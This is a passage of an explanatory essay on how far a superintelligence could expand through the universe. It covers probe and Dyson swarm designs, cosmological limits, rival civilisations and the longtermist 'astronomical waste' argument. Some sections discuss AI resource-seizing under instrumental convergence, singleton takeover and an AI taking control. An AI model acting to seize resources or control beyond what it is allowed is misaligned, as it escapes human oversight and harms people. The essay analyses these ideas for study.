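Tipler's hope of eternal life failed, and so did Freeman Dyson's. Dyson had proposed a way for life to continue forever in a universe that never stops expanding, but Vidal reports that the physicists Krauss and Starkman showed in 2000 that eternal life is impossible in ours. That leaves the cosmic endowment, which is enormous but limited in space and time. In 2005 Kurzweil was still writing that intelligence would saturate the entire universe, which now seems to require faster-than-light travel or some way to stop the universe's expansion from accelerating.

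### From self-improvement to other galaxies

Without Kurzweil's destiny or Tipler's physics, the usual reasoning has five steps:

1. A machine improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. Good's argument supports the first round of improvement, but the expectation that the rounds will go far enough is an extrapolation.
2. The machine develops mature technology, which means it can build nearly anything that physics allows. It is a reasonable argument that machines able to do all of science would get there eventually. The idea that they would get there quickly is an extrapolation, since many experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. In 2005 Kurzweil expected devices in the 2020s that could make almost any product from cheap raw materials, and nobody has built one yet.
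3. The machine captures much of a star's energy with a Dyson swarm, a large set of solar collectors orbiting the star. This step rests mostly on argument, because solar collectors already work and the difficulty is making enough of them.
4. It launches von Neumann probes, spacecraft that can build copies of themselves from materials they find. Bacteria copy themselves from simple chemicals, which is a good argument that self-copying is possible. It is an extrapolation to expect a machine to do it with bare rock after a very long voyage.
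5. The probes spread through the galaxy and then to others. If they can copy themselves reliably at one star, they can probably do so at the next, so this is mainly an argument, although the gaps between galaxies are far longer than those between stars.

None of the five steps explains why the machine would go into space. It might go because of the competition Moravec described, or because it has a goal that more resources would always help it achieve. Someone who expects superintelligence to follow instructions would look instead at what people are likely to ask for.

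Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that the ease of spreading between galaxies sharpens the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens. If the five steps are fairly natural for a technological species, older civilisations in other galaxies have had billions of years to take them, and some should have reached us by now. Perhaps there are no such civilisations, or they destroyed themselves first, or they had no wish to come, or one of the steps is much harder than it looks.

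### Would advanced minds turn inward?

The futurist John Smart favours a version of this last explanation, which he calls the transcension hypothesis. He sees a trend towards doing more with less matter, energy, space and time, and regards the Singularity as its inevitable result. He expects advanced minds to continue this trend, becoming ever smaller and denser until they inhabit something like a black hole, and to leave the rest of the universe alone. If he is right, no superintelligence from Earth will rebuild the galaxies, whatever its values.

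Smart and Kurzweil are looking at much the same trend. Kurzweil thinks computing will reach a limit on how dense it can get, and that intelligence will then expand outward, while Smart thinks computing can keep getting denser. The history of computing cannot settle this, since computers are still nowhere near either man's limit.

Moravec's observation that everything seems further away to a faster mind supports Smart's view. Moravec imagined hardware on which a mind could do a year of thinking in one second. Light takes a little over four years to reach the nearest star, but a message there would seem to take about 130 million years to a mind on that hardware. Such a mind might well prefer to keep everything it cares about close together.

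The usual reply is that every civilisation would have to make the same choice. Kurzweil made this objection in 2002 to the suggestion that aliens are deliberately hiding. He could believe that one civilisation was hiding, but not that all of the millions or billions predicted by optimistic estimates were. Every group within a civilisation that could launch a self-copying probe would also have to decide against it, because one probe would be enough to start the expansion. Smart can answer that turning inward is a law of development, like ageing in animals, rather than a choice. He would then need to show that the law has no exceptions, and an observed trend towards smaller computers is weak evidence for that. Even a mind that lived in a very small space might want distant matter as fuel, or want to keep it from rivals.

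The silence is evidence against there being both many civilisations and easy expansion, but it does not show whether Smart or Kurzweil is right. Smart rejects easy expansion, while Kurzweil concludes that there are not many civilisations and that we are probably in the lead. If Kurzweil is right about that, the reply is much weaker, because the hypothesis would no longer have to hold for millions of alien species, though it would still have to hold for every machine that leaves Earth.

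### The vision inside the AI industry

Kurzweil's title at Google is Principal Researcher and AI Visionary. In his 2024 book, he keeps all six epochs. He places humanity in the fourth and expects the fifth to begin when a machine passes a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges cannot tell its conversation from a person's. He still predicts this for 2029 and the Singularity for about 2045. In the sixth epoch, intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", which is arranged to compute as densely as possible. He seems less interested in this part than he used to be. The 2005 book has nearly thirty pages on the intelligent destiny of the cosmos, while the new book's chapter titles are about topics such as jobs, health and danger.

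Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used similar language to explain why the company had capped its investors' profits. According to Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, he said in a 2019 interview that OpenAI might one day "capture the light cone of all future value". The light cone here is roughly the affectable universe. Altman was talking about how to divide profits, so the remark is weak evidence of what he expected to happen in space. Palladium nevertheless reads it as expressing a sincere belief, common among people who work on AI alignment, that self-improving AI will produce a "singleton", a single agent that controls everything within its reach and expands at close to the speed of light.

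The Palladium essay argues that a singleton is impossible. Any agent that large would need specialised parts, and these would compete for resources and develop conflicting interests. With no outside enemy to unite them, they would eventually fight, and the values the agent started with would not survive. The essay supports this with the history of states and with the failure of a long research effort to design an agent that provably keeps its goals. Neither is conclusive, because states have never been able to make exact copies of their founders, as MacAskill imagines an AI doing, and an agent might be stable for billions of years even if no one can prove it.

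If the Palladium essay is right, machines could still fill the galaxies. It predicts that advanced AI will become a vast new ecosystem under "the law of the jungle", which is close to what Moravec described. But the machines' values would then come from their struggle with one another, and people's choices this century would have little effect on those values.

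## How far a superintelligence could expand, and by what means

Nobody has built a Dyson swarm or a von Neumann probe, so claims that a superintelligence could reach other galaxies have to rest on designs. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) contains a fairly complete one. They wrote about what humans or aliens might do, rather than about superintelligence. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task without help. A superintelligence would presumably develop these abilities sooner.

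### Taking Mercury apart

The design starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A tenth of their power launches rock into space, and the rest goes to refining and waste. It takes five years to turn half of the rock into solar collectors orbiting the sun, which beam power back to Mercury to launch more rock.

On these figures, the first panels lift about 33 kilograms of rock a second, which over five years provides enough material for almost 700 square kilometres of new collectors. The process speeds up so much that most of Mercury's mass leaves in the last four years, and the planet is gone after 31 years and 85 days. Half of the planet ends up in the Dyson swarm, which would be enough to surround the sun with a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

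The 31-year figure follows from the assumptions and is not a forecast. It depends most on the processing time. If processing took fifty years instead of five, the job would take two or three centuries. That is still very short by astronomical standards, and Armstrong and Sandberg reasonably conclude that the details matter little as long as each batch of collectors can power the mining for a larger one. It is less clear that machines could run the whole process unattended, including digging out the planet's hot metal core.

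### Six hours of sunlight

The swarm then powers the launch of the probes. Each probe carries a replicator, the part that copies itself on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg put the replicator's mass at 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They base this figure mostly on biology. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and an acorn grows into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the mass of the replicator in a self-copying probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on very cautious assumptions.

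Electromagnetic guns give the probe its speed, so it needs fuel only to stop. This is still expensive, because a rocket must also slow down all the fuel it has not yet burned. The equation for a rocket near the speed of light is

Δv = c · tanh[(u/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)]

where Δv is the change in speed, c is the speed of light, u is the effective exhaust speed, and m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after the burn. For a fusion rocket, Armstrong and Sandberg put u at 8.4% of c. To stop from 80% of c, the probe must start out about 450,000 times heavier than its replicator. That comes to 13.6 tonnes, which they round up to 15.

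The time the launch takes follows in four steps:

1. A 15-tonne probe moving at 80% of c has a kinetic energy of 9.0 × 10²⁰ joules.
2. Probes launched at that speed can reach 762 million galaxies. Sending two to each takes 1.52 billion probes and 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules.
3. The sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The swarm captures a third of this and the guns turn half of that into motion, which leaves 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts.
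4. Dividing the energy by the power gives about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

A 500-tonne replicator is about 17 million times heavier than a 30-gram one. The probes' mass and the energy required grow in proportion, so the time needed rises from six hours to 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg repeat the calculation for three other ways of stopping.

| How the probe stops | Launch speed | Probe mass (30 g replicator) | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g | Launch time, 500 t |
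|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% of c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% of c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% of c | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% of c | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

A probe without a rocket relies on the expansion of space to slow down, which works only for the most distant galaxies. The antimatter figure is optimistic because it includes only the energy stored in the fuel and leaves out the energy lost in making it.

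All the probes leave from near the sun and fly straight to their targets. Reaching a distant galaxy takes no more launch energy than reaching a near one, only more time, so the probes don't need to hop from star to star as earlier writers usually imagined settlers doing. On arrival, each replicator builds its own swarm and sends probes to the stars around it. Nearly every reachable star is then only two or three generations of machines away from the sun, so copies have few chances to drift from the original.

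### Dust and rockets

Armstrong and Sandberg name their assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design. At 99% of c, a grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram hits as hard as a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

R = exp(d · A · ρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the furthest galaxies R is about 31, so they send 40. The paper once prints the distance to these galaxies as 4.09 megaparsecs, but its table gives 4.09 gigaparsecs (about 13 billion light years), and only the larger figure produces an R anywhere near 31.

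Because the formula is exponential, ten times as much dust would raise R from 31 to about 7 × 10¹⁴. Armstrong and Sandberg say that expanding beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies bound to ours by gravity, would then be hard. This seems too pessimistic. By their own formula, the millions of galaxies at a tenth of the maximum distance would still need only 31 probes each.

They may be too optimistic about the size of the probe, which they assume can fold up to a cross-section of one square centimetre for the voyage. A 15-tonne probe that thin would be 150 kilometres long if it were as dense as water. A wider probe would need shielding, which they mention but leave out of the calculation.

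Less efficient rockets would be a smaller obstacle. If fusion engines were half as efficient as the paper assumes, each probe would weigh about 3,000 tonnes and the launch would take seven weeks.

Energy is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, since even 11,400 years is short compared with the voyage. It is more doubtful that any machine would still work after billions of years in flight. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that there may be an unknown limit on how long machines can last, and no experiment comes close to testing this.

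### The edge of the affectable universe

However good the probes are, the expansion of space limits where they can go. Cosmologists describe the expansion with a scale factor a(t), which is 1 today and 2 when distances between far-apart galaxies have doubled. Measured in today's distances, a light signal sent now will eventually cover

R = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future.

In the standard model of cosmology, the expansion of space accelerates until distances double every 12 billion years or so. Light sent today can therefore reach only galaxies that are now within a fixed distance, whereas if space expanded at a steady rate, it could eventually reach any galaxy. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years. The sphere of that radius is the affectable universe, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those in the observable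 universe.

The sphere is shrinking. Its radius falls by about a light year each year, and three more galaxies pass out of reach. That is one part in 5 billion of the total. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years only the Local Group would be left. (What such losses matter morally is a separate question.)

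Speed matters much more than an early start. A ship travelling at a constant fraction of the speed of light can cover only that fraction of the distance light could, and the reachable volume scales with the cube of the distance. At 10% of the speed of light, a civilisation could therefore reach only a thousandth of the galaxies it could reach at light speed. Even at light speed, Ord calculates that it would take 30 billion years to reach half of those galaxies and 100 billion years to reach 99%.

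Armstrong and Sandberg find only about 4 billion galaxies within reach of even their fastest probes. They count only "bright" galaxies, which are less than half as common as the galaxies in the estimate Ord uses. Their probes also coast, so the expansion of space gradually slows them. A probe launched at 99% of the speed of light travels about 13.3 billion light years, while one that maintained that speed would travel 16.3 billion.

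The loss is larger for slow probes. A probe launched at 50% of the speed of light that coasts the whole way travels about 4 billion light years, but one that stopped often to relaunch at that speed could go twice as far and reach eight times the volume. Flying straight to every galaxy is simple, but unless the probes are very fast, they miss most of the volume they could reach by stopping to relaunch.

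The number of galaxies is also only a rough guide to what a civilisation could use. About 98% of the matter in the affectable universe is dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas so thin that it may be useless. But dropping matter into a black hole could release 5.7% of its mass as energy, while stars will turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light. A superintelligence that learned to do this would have far more energy than any Dyson swarm could collect, and would lose little if many stars burned out before it arrived.

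### Why a machine might expand whatever it wanted

More matter and energy would help with nearly every goal, so machines with different final goals would probably all try to acquire them. AI theorists call this the instrumental convergence thesis. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, applies it to aliens. He suggests that even if advanced species tend to give up all interest in wealth, the results of their accidents with carelessly designed superintelligence may be among the largest things visible in the universe.

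A superintelligence might expand into space even if its goal had nothing to do with space. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose goal concerns only its home planet. It could still use distant resources to build fortifications to protect the planet and computers to work out better ways to run it. Each addition might help very little, but expanding would also take less and less effort.

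Olson shows that this motive runs out part of the way. A colony is useless to such a machine unless it can at least send a signal home. Suppose the probes travel at a fraction v of the speed of light. While a probe covers a distance R₁, light could have covered R₁/v, and the signal home must then cover R₁ again. Both have to fit within the total distance that light can ever travel from now:

R₁/v + R₁ = R_max

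The region within R₁ makes up 1/(1 + v)³ of the volume the probes could eventually reach. At 26% of c, this is half. Near the speed of light it is an eighth, so the other seven-eighths would be worth nothing to a machine that cared only about home. It would have no defensive reason to go further either, because by the time a colony arrived beyond R₁, nothing setting out from there could ever reach home. An eighth of the affectable universe still contains more than two billion galaxies.

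Distant computers may also be less useful than Bostrom's example suggests. Ord points out that computing takes less energy at lower temperatures, and that the universe will be vastly colder in a few hundred billion years. Computers in other groups of galaxies would have to send their results home before it gets that cold, because the expansion of the universe would cut them off after about 150 billion years. If cold computing works as well as the theory allows, which some physicists dispute, one galaxy used later might do as much computing as a billion used before the cutoff. A superintelligence willing to wait might then prefer to gather as much matter as it could in one place.

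Security could be a stronger motive. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation with no use for the galaxies might occupy them to stop anyone else from doing so. A dissident group could leave at nearly the speed of light, and nobody could catch it. The safest precaution would be to have "police probes" waiting at every destination. The same reasoning applies to aliens. Each side might be happy to leave the universe empty but afraid that the other would not, and if settling it takes six hours of the sun's energy output, even a slight fear could be enough to make them do it.

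How far this goes depends on whether there are rivals. A superintelligence with firm control over all its parts would have no dissidents. Its only potential rivals would be aliens and its own colonies, whose values might change. A machine with a modest goal might judge that the risk of colonies becoming rivals outweighs any benefit of founding them. Olson also makes an exception for systems that people have carefully designed not to seize resources. The claim that a superintelligence would expand whatever its goal is therefore too strong. The argument works best for goals with no natural stopping point, such as making as much of something as possible. A machine with such a goal would have no reason to stop at R₁.

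### Other civilisations

Ord's 20 billion galaxies are available only if nobody else takes them. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, argue that others are already taking them. They assume that life must pass through several very unlikely steps to reach the human level. If there are n such steps, the chance of passing them all grows as the nth power of time. With six steps, a planet that lasts ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most advanced life should then appear on long-lived planets in the distant future, which makes humans strangely early. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three such steps and no suitable planet lasts 50 billion years.

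Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that "loud" civilisations expand quickly, visibly change the space they fill, and prevent new civilisations from arising there, so a species like ours can only appear before they come. The model has three parameters. The number of hard steps is estimated from the history of life on Earth. To estimate how often loud civilisations arise, Hanson and colleagues assume that our place in the order of arrival is random. They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no loud civilisations. We would see a slowly expanding civilisation long before it reached us, but one expanding at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after its own light.

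"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness" estimates that loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If Earth's successors reached the top of that range, they would control about one in 700 of the galaxies Ord counts as reachable.

Olson's 2017 paper considers what happens if astronomers see a rival. Suppose one comes into view 3 billion light years away just as we set out, and both sides travel at the same speed. His formulas imply that at half the speed of light, we would get about 35% of the volume we could have filled alone. At 90%, we would get only about 6%, because the rival has kept expanding since the light we see left it. Two such rivals 90 degrees apart in the sky would block us in every direction if ships could go faster than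 about 76% of the speed of light.

All of this is speculative, since Earth is the only planet known to have intelligent life. The model also assumes that we would notice an expanding civilisation. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) objects that machines might expand without building anything conspicuous, so an empty-looking sky would not rule them out. In that case, rivals could be slower and closer than Hanson and colleagues infer. Intelligent life could also be so rare that nobody else is within reach, in which case Ord's figure needs no correction.

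### If dark energy changes

Ord's limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, has a constant density. Since 2024 there has been some reason to doubt this, mainly because of measurements by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) explains how DESI measures the expansion. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be about 490 million light years apart than at other distances. Astronomers measure how large this separation appears at different distances from us to work out how fast space was expanding at different times.

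Evidence for changing dark energy appears only when astronomers combine the DESI map with other measurements. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) gives the March 2025 figures as 3.1σ when the map is combined with the afterglow of the Big Bang, and 2.8σ to 4.2σ when supernovae are also included, depending on which set of supernovae is used. Physicists usually want 5σ before they claim a discovery.

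DESI's evidence that dark energy changes over time weakened a little in the summer of 2026. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) added a more precise measurement of the early expansion, using hydrogen clouds in front of distant quasars. The preference for changing dark energy is now 2.7σ when DESI's data are combined with measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow, and 3.2σ when supernovae are also included. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 2.7σ result about once in 140 tries.

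Other evidence still suggests that dark energy is changing. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reports that a new catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars supports this idea. *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the final results of the separate Dark Energy Survey do not quite fit the standard model either. Experts remain divided. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans, who is "very convinced" that the expansion may differ from what the standard model predicts, and the cosmologist George Efstathiou, who is sure that the DESI team has misread its data.

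Dark energy's effect on which galaxies are reachable depends on w, its pressure divided by its energy density. Ord works out the consequences of different values of w.

| Long-run value of w | Future of the universe | Galaxies in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | Space tears apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms | Limited, with far less time to use them |
| −1 (constant density) | Expansion becomes exponential | About 20 billion |
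| Between −1 and −1/3 | Expansion keeps accelerating, but more slowly | Still a finite number |
| Above −1/3 | Acceleration ends | No fixed limit |

*Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) lists the 2025 estimates of w today. DESI and the Big Bang's afterglow give −0.42 ± 0.21, and adding one set of supernovae gives −0.84 ± 0.055. In both cases w is rising. If the trend in the second estimate continued, w would pass −1/3 when the universe was about 1.8 times its present size, and the edge of the affectable universe would disappear. Fading dark energy would then put more galaxies within reach. But the trend comes from a formula astronomers fitted to past data, and nobody knows whether it will hold in the future.

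Even if there were no limit to how far a civilisation could travel, Ord doubts that it would get unlimited resources. Most matter may have decayed before a ship arrived, and in a large enough universe other civilisations would eventually claim their own shares. Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that the universe's expansion will reverse and end in a Big Crunch. If space is flat, as it appears to be, this would require dark energy to start pulling matter together, not just to fade. Any civilisation would then have limited time, however many galaxies it had reached.

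## The argument from astronomical waste

Even if a superintelligence could use billions of galaxies, we would still need an argument for caring whether it does. The best-known one is in the paper where Bostrom introduced the phrase "astronomical waste".

Bostrom doesn't number his premises, but the argument depends on six:

1. The resources are usable. A civilisation from Earth could eventually settle other stars and use their matter and energy.
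2. They could support an enormous number of lives worth living.
3. The value of these lives adds up, so one more good life makes the outcome better however many there already are.
4. Later lives count no less than present ones.
5. What people do now changes the probability that civilisation gets that far.
6. People should do whatever has the highest expected value.

It follows that people should try above all to raise the chance that civilisation survives to use these resources well, even if they can raise it only slightly.

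Premises 1 and 5 are empirical. Premises 3 and 4 are moral, and premise 6 is about both morality and rational choice. Premise 2 is mixed, because it depends on what a future civilisation could build, whether computers can be conscious, and what makes a life worth living. Bostrom calls it a weak assumption. Most people think typical lives today are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster of galaxies could presumably provide conditions at least that good. This is a reason to think that it could provide those conditions, but not that it would.

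The argument depends heavily on premise 3. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) points out that the futures longtermists most want to bring about contain a very large number of people, although the future might instead contain just one individual the size of a galaxy. Bostrom allows that the sum could include friendship, character and beauty as well as pleasure, and that some of what matters, such as diversity, might grow more slowly as the population rises. He thinks the conclusion still holds as long as a significant part of the value adds up.

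He also thinks that premise 4 could tolerate some discounting of later lives. This seems true only if the discount rate is extremely low or falls over time. At a constant 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about a twenty-thousandth of a life today, and 10⁵⁸ lives 15,000 years from now would together count for less than one life today.

### How many lives

To estimate what delay costs, Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own. It is a small part of what might be reachable, but the larger the region, the less sure anyone can be that aliens will not have settled some of it first. The calculation runs as follows:

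1. The supercluster contains roughly 10¹³ stars.
2. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, so all the stars together could support 10⁵⁵.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer, and simulating realistic surroundings adds little. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ simulated people alive at once.
4. If each of them lives for a century, a century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives. There are about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds in a century, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

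His more cautious version leaves out simulated people. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. That is about 10¹⁵ times smaller than the figure that includes simulated people. If simulated people would have no experiences, only the smaller figure is relevant.

Bostrom mentions a much higher estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives a century, from an early version of a paper by the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The estimate depends on how fast entropy is increasing in the supercluster, and it assumes that a civilisation could have used all of the lost order. Bostrom didn't use the estimate because he wanted a lower bound and no known technology comes close to that efficiency. In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, Ćirković suggests that cosmology may raise urgent policy questions,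 although most people assume that it matters only in the extremely distant future.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates the total number of possible lives instead of the loss per second. In a passage quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, he supposes that the cosmic endowment could supply 10⁸⁵ computer operations. Simulating a human brain closely enough to reproduce the person's mind would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second, ten times his 2003 figure. A hundred years of experience would then take some 10²⁷ operations, so the endowment could support about 10⁵⁸ lives. If the happiness of each life were one teardrop, he writes, the tears would fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. He adds that it is "really important that we make sure these truly are tears of joy".

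Bostrom's assumptions about computing are much bolder than in 2003, though he describes them as conservative. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) puts the number of reachable stars at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. Even with 10²⁰ stars, each would have to power 10⁶⁵ operations over its lifetime. If a star shines for about 10¹⁸ seconds, or 30 billion years, that comes to 10⁴⁷ operations a second, 100,000 times the 2003 figure. It is also about the most that the sun could power at room temperature if every operation used only the thermodynamic minimum for erasing one bit. Colder computers could do more, so 10⁵⁸ is not an upper limit, but reaching it would take extremely efficient machines around nearly every reachable star.

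For comparison, Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, give six smaller scenarios, which they take from work by Newberry.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, biological | 10¹⁰ lives a century for a million years | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital | 10¹⁴ lives a century for a million years | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar system, biological | 10¹⁹ lives a century for ten billion years | 10²⁷ |
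| Solar system, digital | 10²³ lives a century for a billion years | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way, biological | 10²⁵ lives a century for ten trillion years | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital | 10³⁴ lives a century for ten trillion years | 10⁴⁵ |
| All reachable stars, biological (Bostrom) | One star in ten has a planet where a billion people live for a billion years | 10³⁵ |
| All reachable stars, digital (Bostrom) | 10⁸⁵ operations, at 10²⁷ per life | 10⁵⁸ |

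The number of galaxies affects these estimates less than the assumptions about population do. Newberry's biological estimate for the Milky Way is higher than Bostrom's for every star within reach, because Newberry assumes a denser population that lasts ten thousand times as long. Moving from one galaxy to all those within reach multiplies the number of stars by about 10⁹, while switching from biological to digital people multiplies Bostrom's total by 10²³. Someone who doubts that computers can be conscious should therefore reduce the estimate far more than someone who doubts that anyone will ever leave the Milky Way.

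### Why the argument favours safety over speed

Bringing settlement forward by one second would add 10²⁹ lives, or 10¹³ on the cautious estimate, which hardly any charity could match. But Bostrom argues for caution over haste, because civilisation might never settle the stars at all.

Suppose that the resources last for T years and a civilisation uses them at a steady rate. A delay of D years then loses a fraction D/T of the total value. Raising the probability of success by p gains a fraction p. The delay is worth accepting if

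D < p · T

If T is a billion years and p is one percentage point, the delay can be as long as ten million years. Bostrom writes "over 10 million" because galaxies last for several billion years. Ord's figures for how quickly galaxies become unreachable give a similar answer, since losing 1% of them would take about 50 million years.

The number of lives cancels out of this comparison, so the result is the same whether the total is 10³⁵ or 10⁵⁸. It depends only on the resources lasting far longer than any delay people could realistically cause. A ten-year delay would be worth accepting if it reduced existential risk by more than one in a hundred million.

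Delay has to reduce the risk overall, though, and waiting also leaves civilisation exposed to dangers such as nuclear war. If these amounted to a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe per century, ten years of waiting would carry a risk of one in ten thousand. That would be ten thousand times worse than the starlight lost over the same ten years. For anyone who accepts all six premises, the best argument for hurrying would therefore also be about risk, and the waste itself would hardly matter. (Bostrom thinks that someone who cares only about people who will exist anyway has more reason to hurry.)

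### Maxipok

Bostrom concluded in 2003 that reducing existential risk should be by far the highest priority for utilitarians. He had already proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, in a 2002 paper on existential risks. Under Maxipok, people who are trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. They can apply the rule without estimating how good the various OK outcomes would be.

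That convenience depends on a further premise, which is that people can't do much to make one OK outcome better than another. *Beyond Existential Risk* tests this by dividing the expected benefit of an action x into two parts:

(Pₓ − P_b) · K_b + Pₓ · (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript b marks what would happen without the action. In the essay's example, a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes civilisation 5% worse. The first part is then 0.01 × 100, or +1, and the second is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. Someone following maxipok would count only the first part and so support a government that does more harm than good.

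The second part would always be small if every future that anyone could produce were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. The essay calls this Dichotomy. Bostrom believes something like it because any civilisation that starts out good enough might gradually find its way to the best course.

The essay replies that a dictator with permanent power could find out what is good and not care, or avoid finding out. A more subtle defence of Dichotomy is that people who become rich enough run out of selfish uses for their money and spend the rest on moral aims. But those aims might be mistaken. They might build endless temples to a favourite god, for example. Some selfish wants also never run out, as when many people each want to be the richest. Different groups might also divide up the galaxies and use them well in some places and badly in others.

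In these cases the future would have a middling value, and Dichotomy would be false. This is a good reason not to follow Maxipok strictly. But it weakens the six premises much less, since bad values that lasted for billions of years would also be an astronomical loss.

### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill argue for a broader conclusion from weaker premises. Their version of strong longtermism is about the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money or which career someone chooses. They hold that in these decisions, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and that most of its benefit comes in the far future. They define the far future as everything from about a century from now.

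To support this, Greaves and MacAskill compare the far-future benefits of several kinds of spending with the near-future benefits of insecticide-treated bednets. Bednets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives for every $100. The table shows their estimates of how many future lives, or the equivalent in value, $100 would save in expectation.

| Spending | If 10²⁴ future lives are expected | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
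|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

The last column assumes no space settlement and no digital people. Compared with bednets, asteroid detection then does far worse and pandemic preparation slightly worse, but work on AI does 4,000 times better. On these figures, AI work would match bednets if the future held only 25 billion lives, which is about two and a half centuries at ten billion lives a century. Their case for giving priority to AI therefore does not depend on settling space.

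The argument does depend on their estimates about AI. They assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and they think that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. On these estimates, the spending would lower the risk by at least one in 100,000. The 0.1% is well below the median of 5% in a survey of 352 AI researchers that they cite. The 1% is much harder to check, and they acknowledge that there is no hard evidence on how cost-effective AI safety work is. They argue that AI spending would be less cost-effective than bednets only on very pessimistic assumptions, for example if there were 10¹⁴ future lives at stake and both the 0.1% and the 1% were really 0.001%. They consider that combination unreasonable, but this is only their judgement. They also wrote when the only major foundation focusing on AI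 risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it, and they are unsure whether their conclusion would hold if the world already spent a great deal on the far future.

The argument starts by assuming that value is total welfare and that people should maximise its expected value, but some of this can be dropped. A risk-averse person has more reason to prevent catastrophes, and giving extra weight to the worst-off changes little. The argument also doesn't need the claim that it is bad if happy people never exist. That claim matters to the case for preventing extinction, but an AI that took control might create a large population of its own, and almost everyone agrees that it is better for a population to have good lives than bad ones. For the same reason, pessimists who expect the future to contain more bad than good should still want to improve a future that will happen anyway.

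Two premises are harder to drop. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount rate on future welfare would defeat the argument. They also say that its possible reliance on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits is one of the weakest points in their case. They reply that a billion dollars changes the risk by one in 100,000, and that people wear a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride because of a smaller risk, a one-in-a-million chance of dying. This reply works better for governments than for individuals, since someone who gives $10,000 might change the risk by only one in ten billion.

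Strong longtermism, as described so far, is a claim about which options are best. Greaves and MacAskill also think that people ought to choose these options, even if morality is about more than good consequences. They argue that when the stakes are very high, people ought to choose a nearly best option as long as it violates no serious moral constraint and requires only a fairly small personal sacrifice. In wartime, for example, people generally lose the right to keep consuming luxuries. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen disputes the inference from high stakes to duty.

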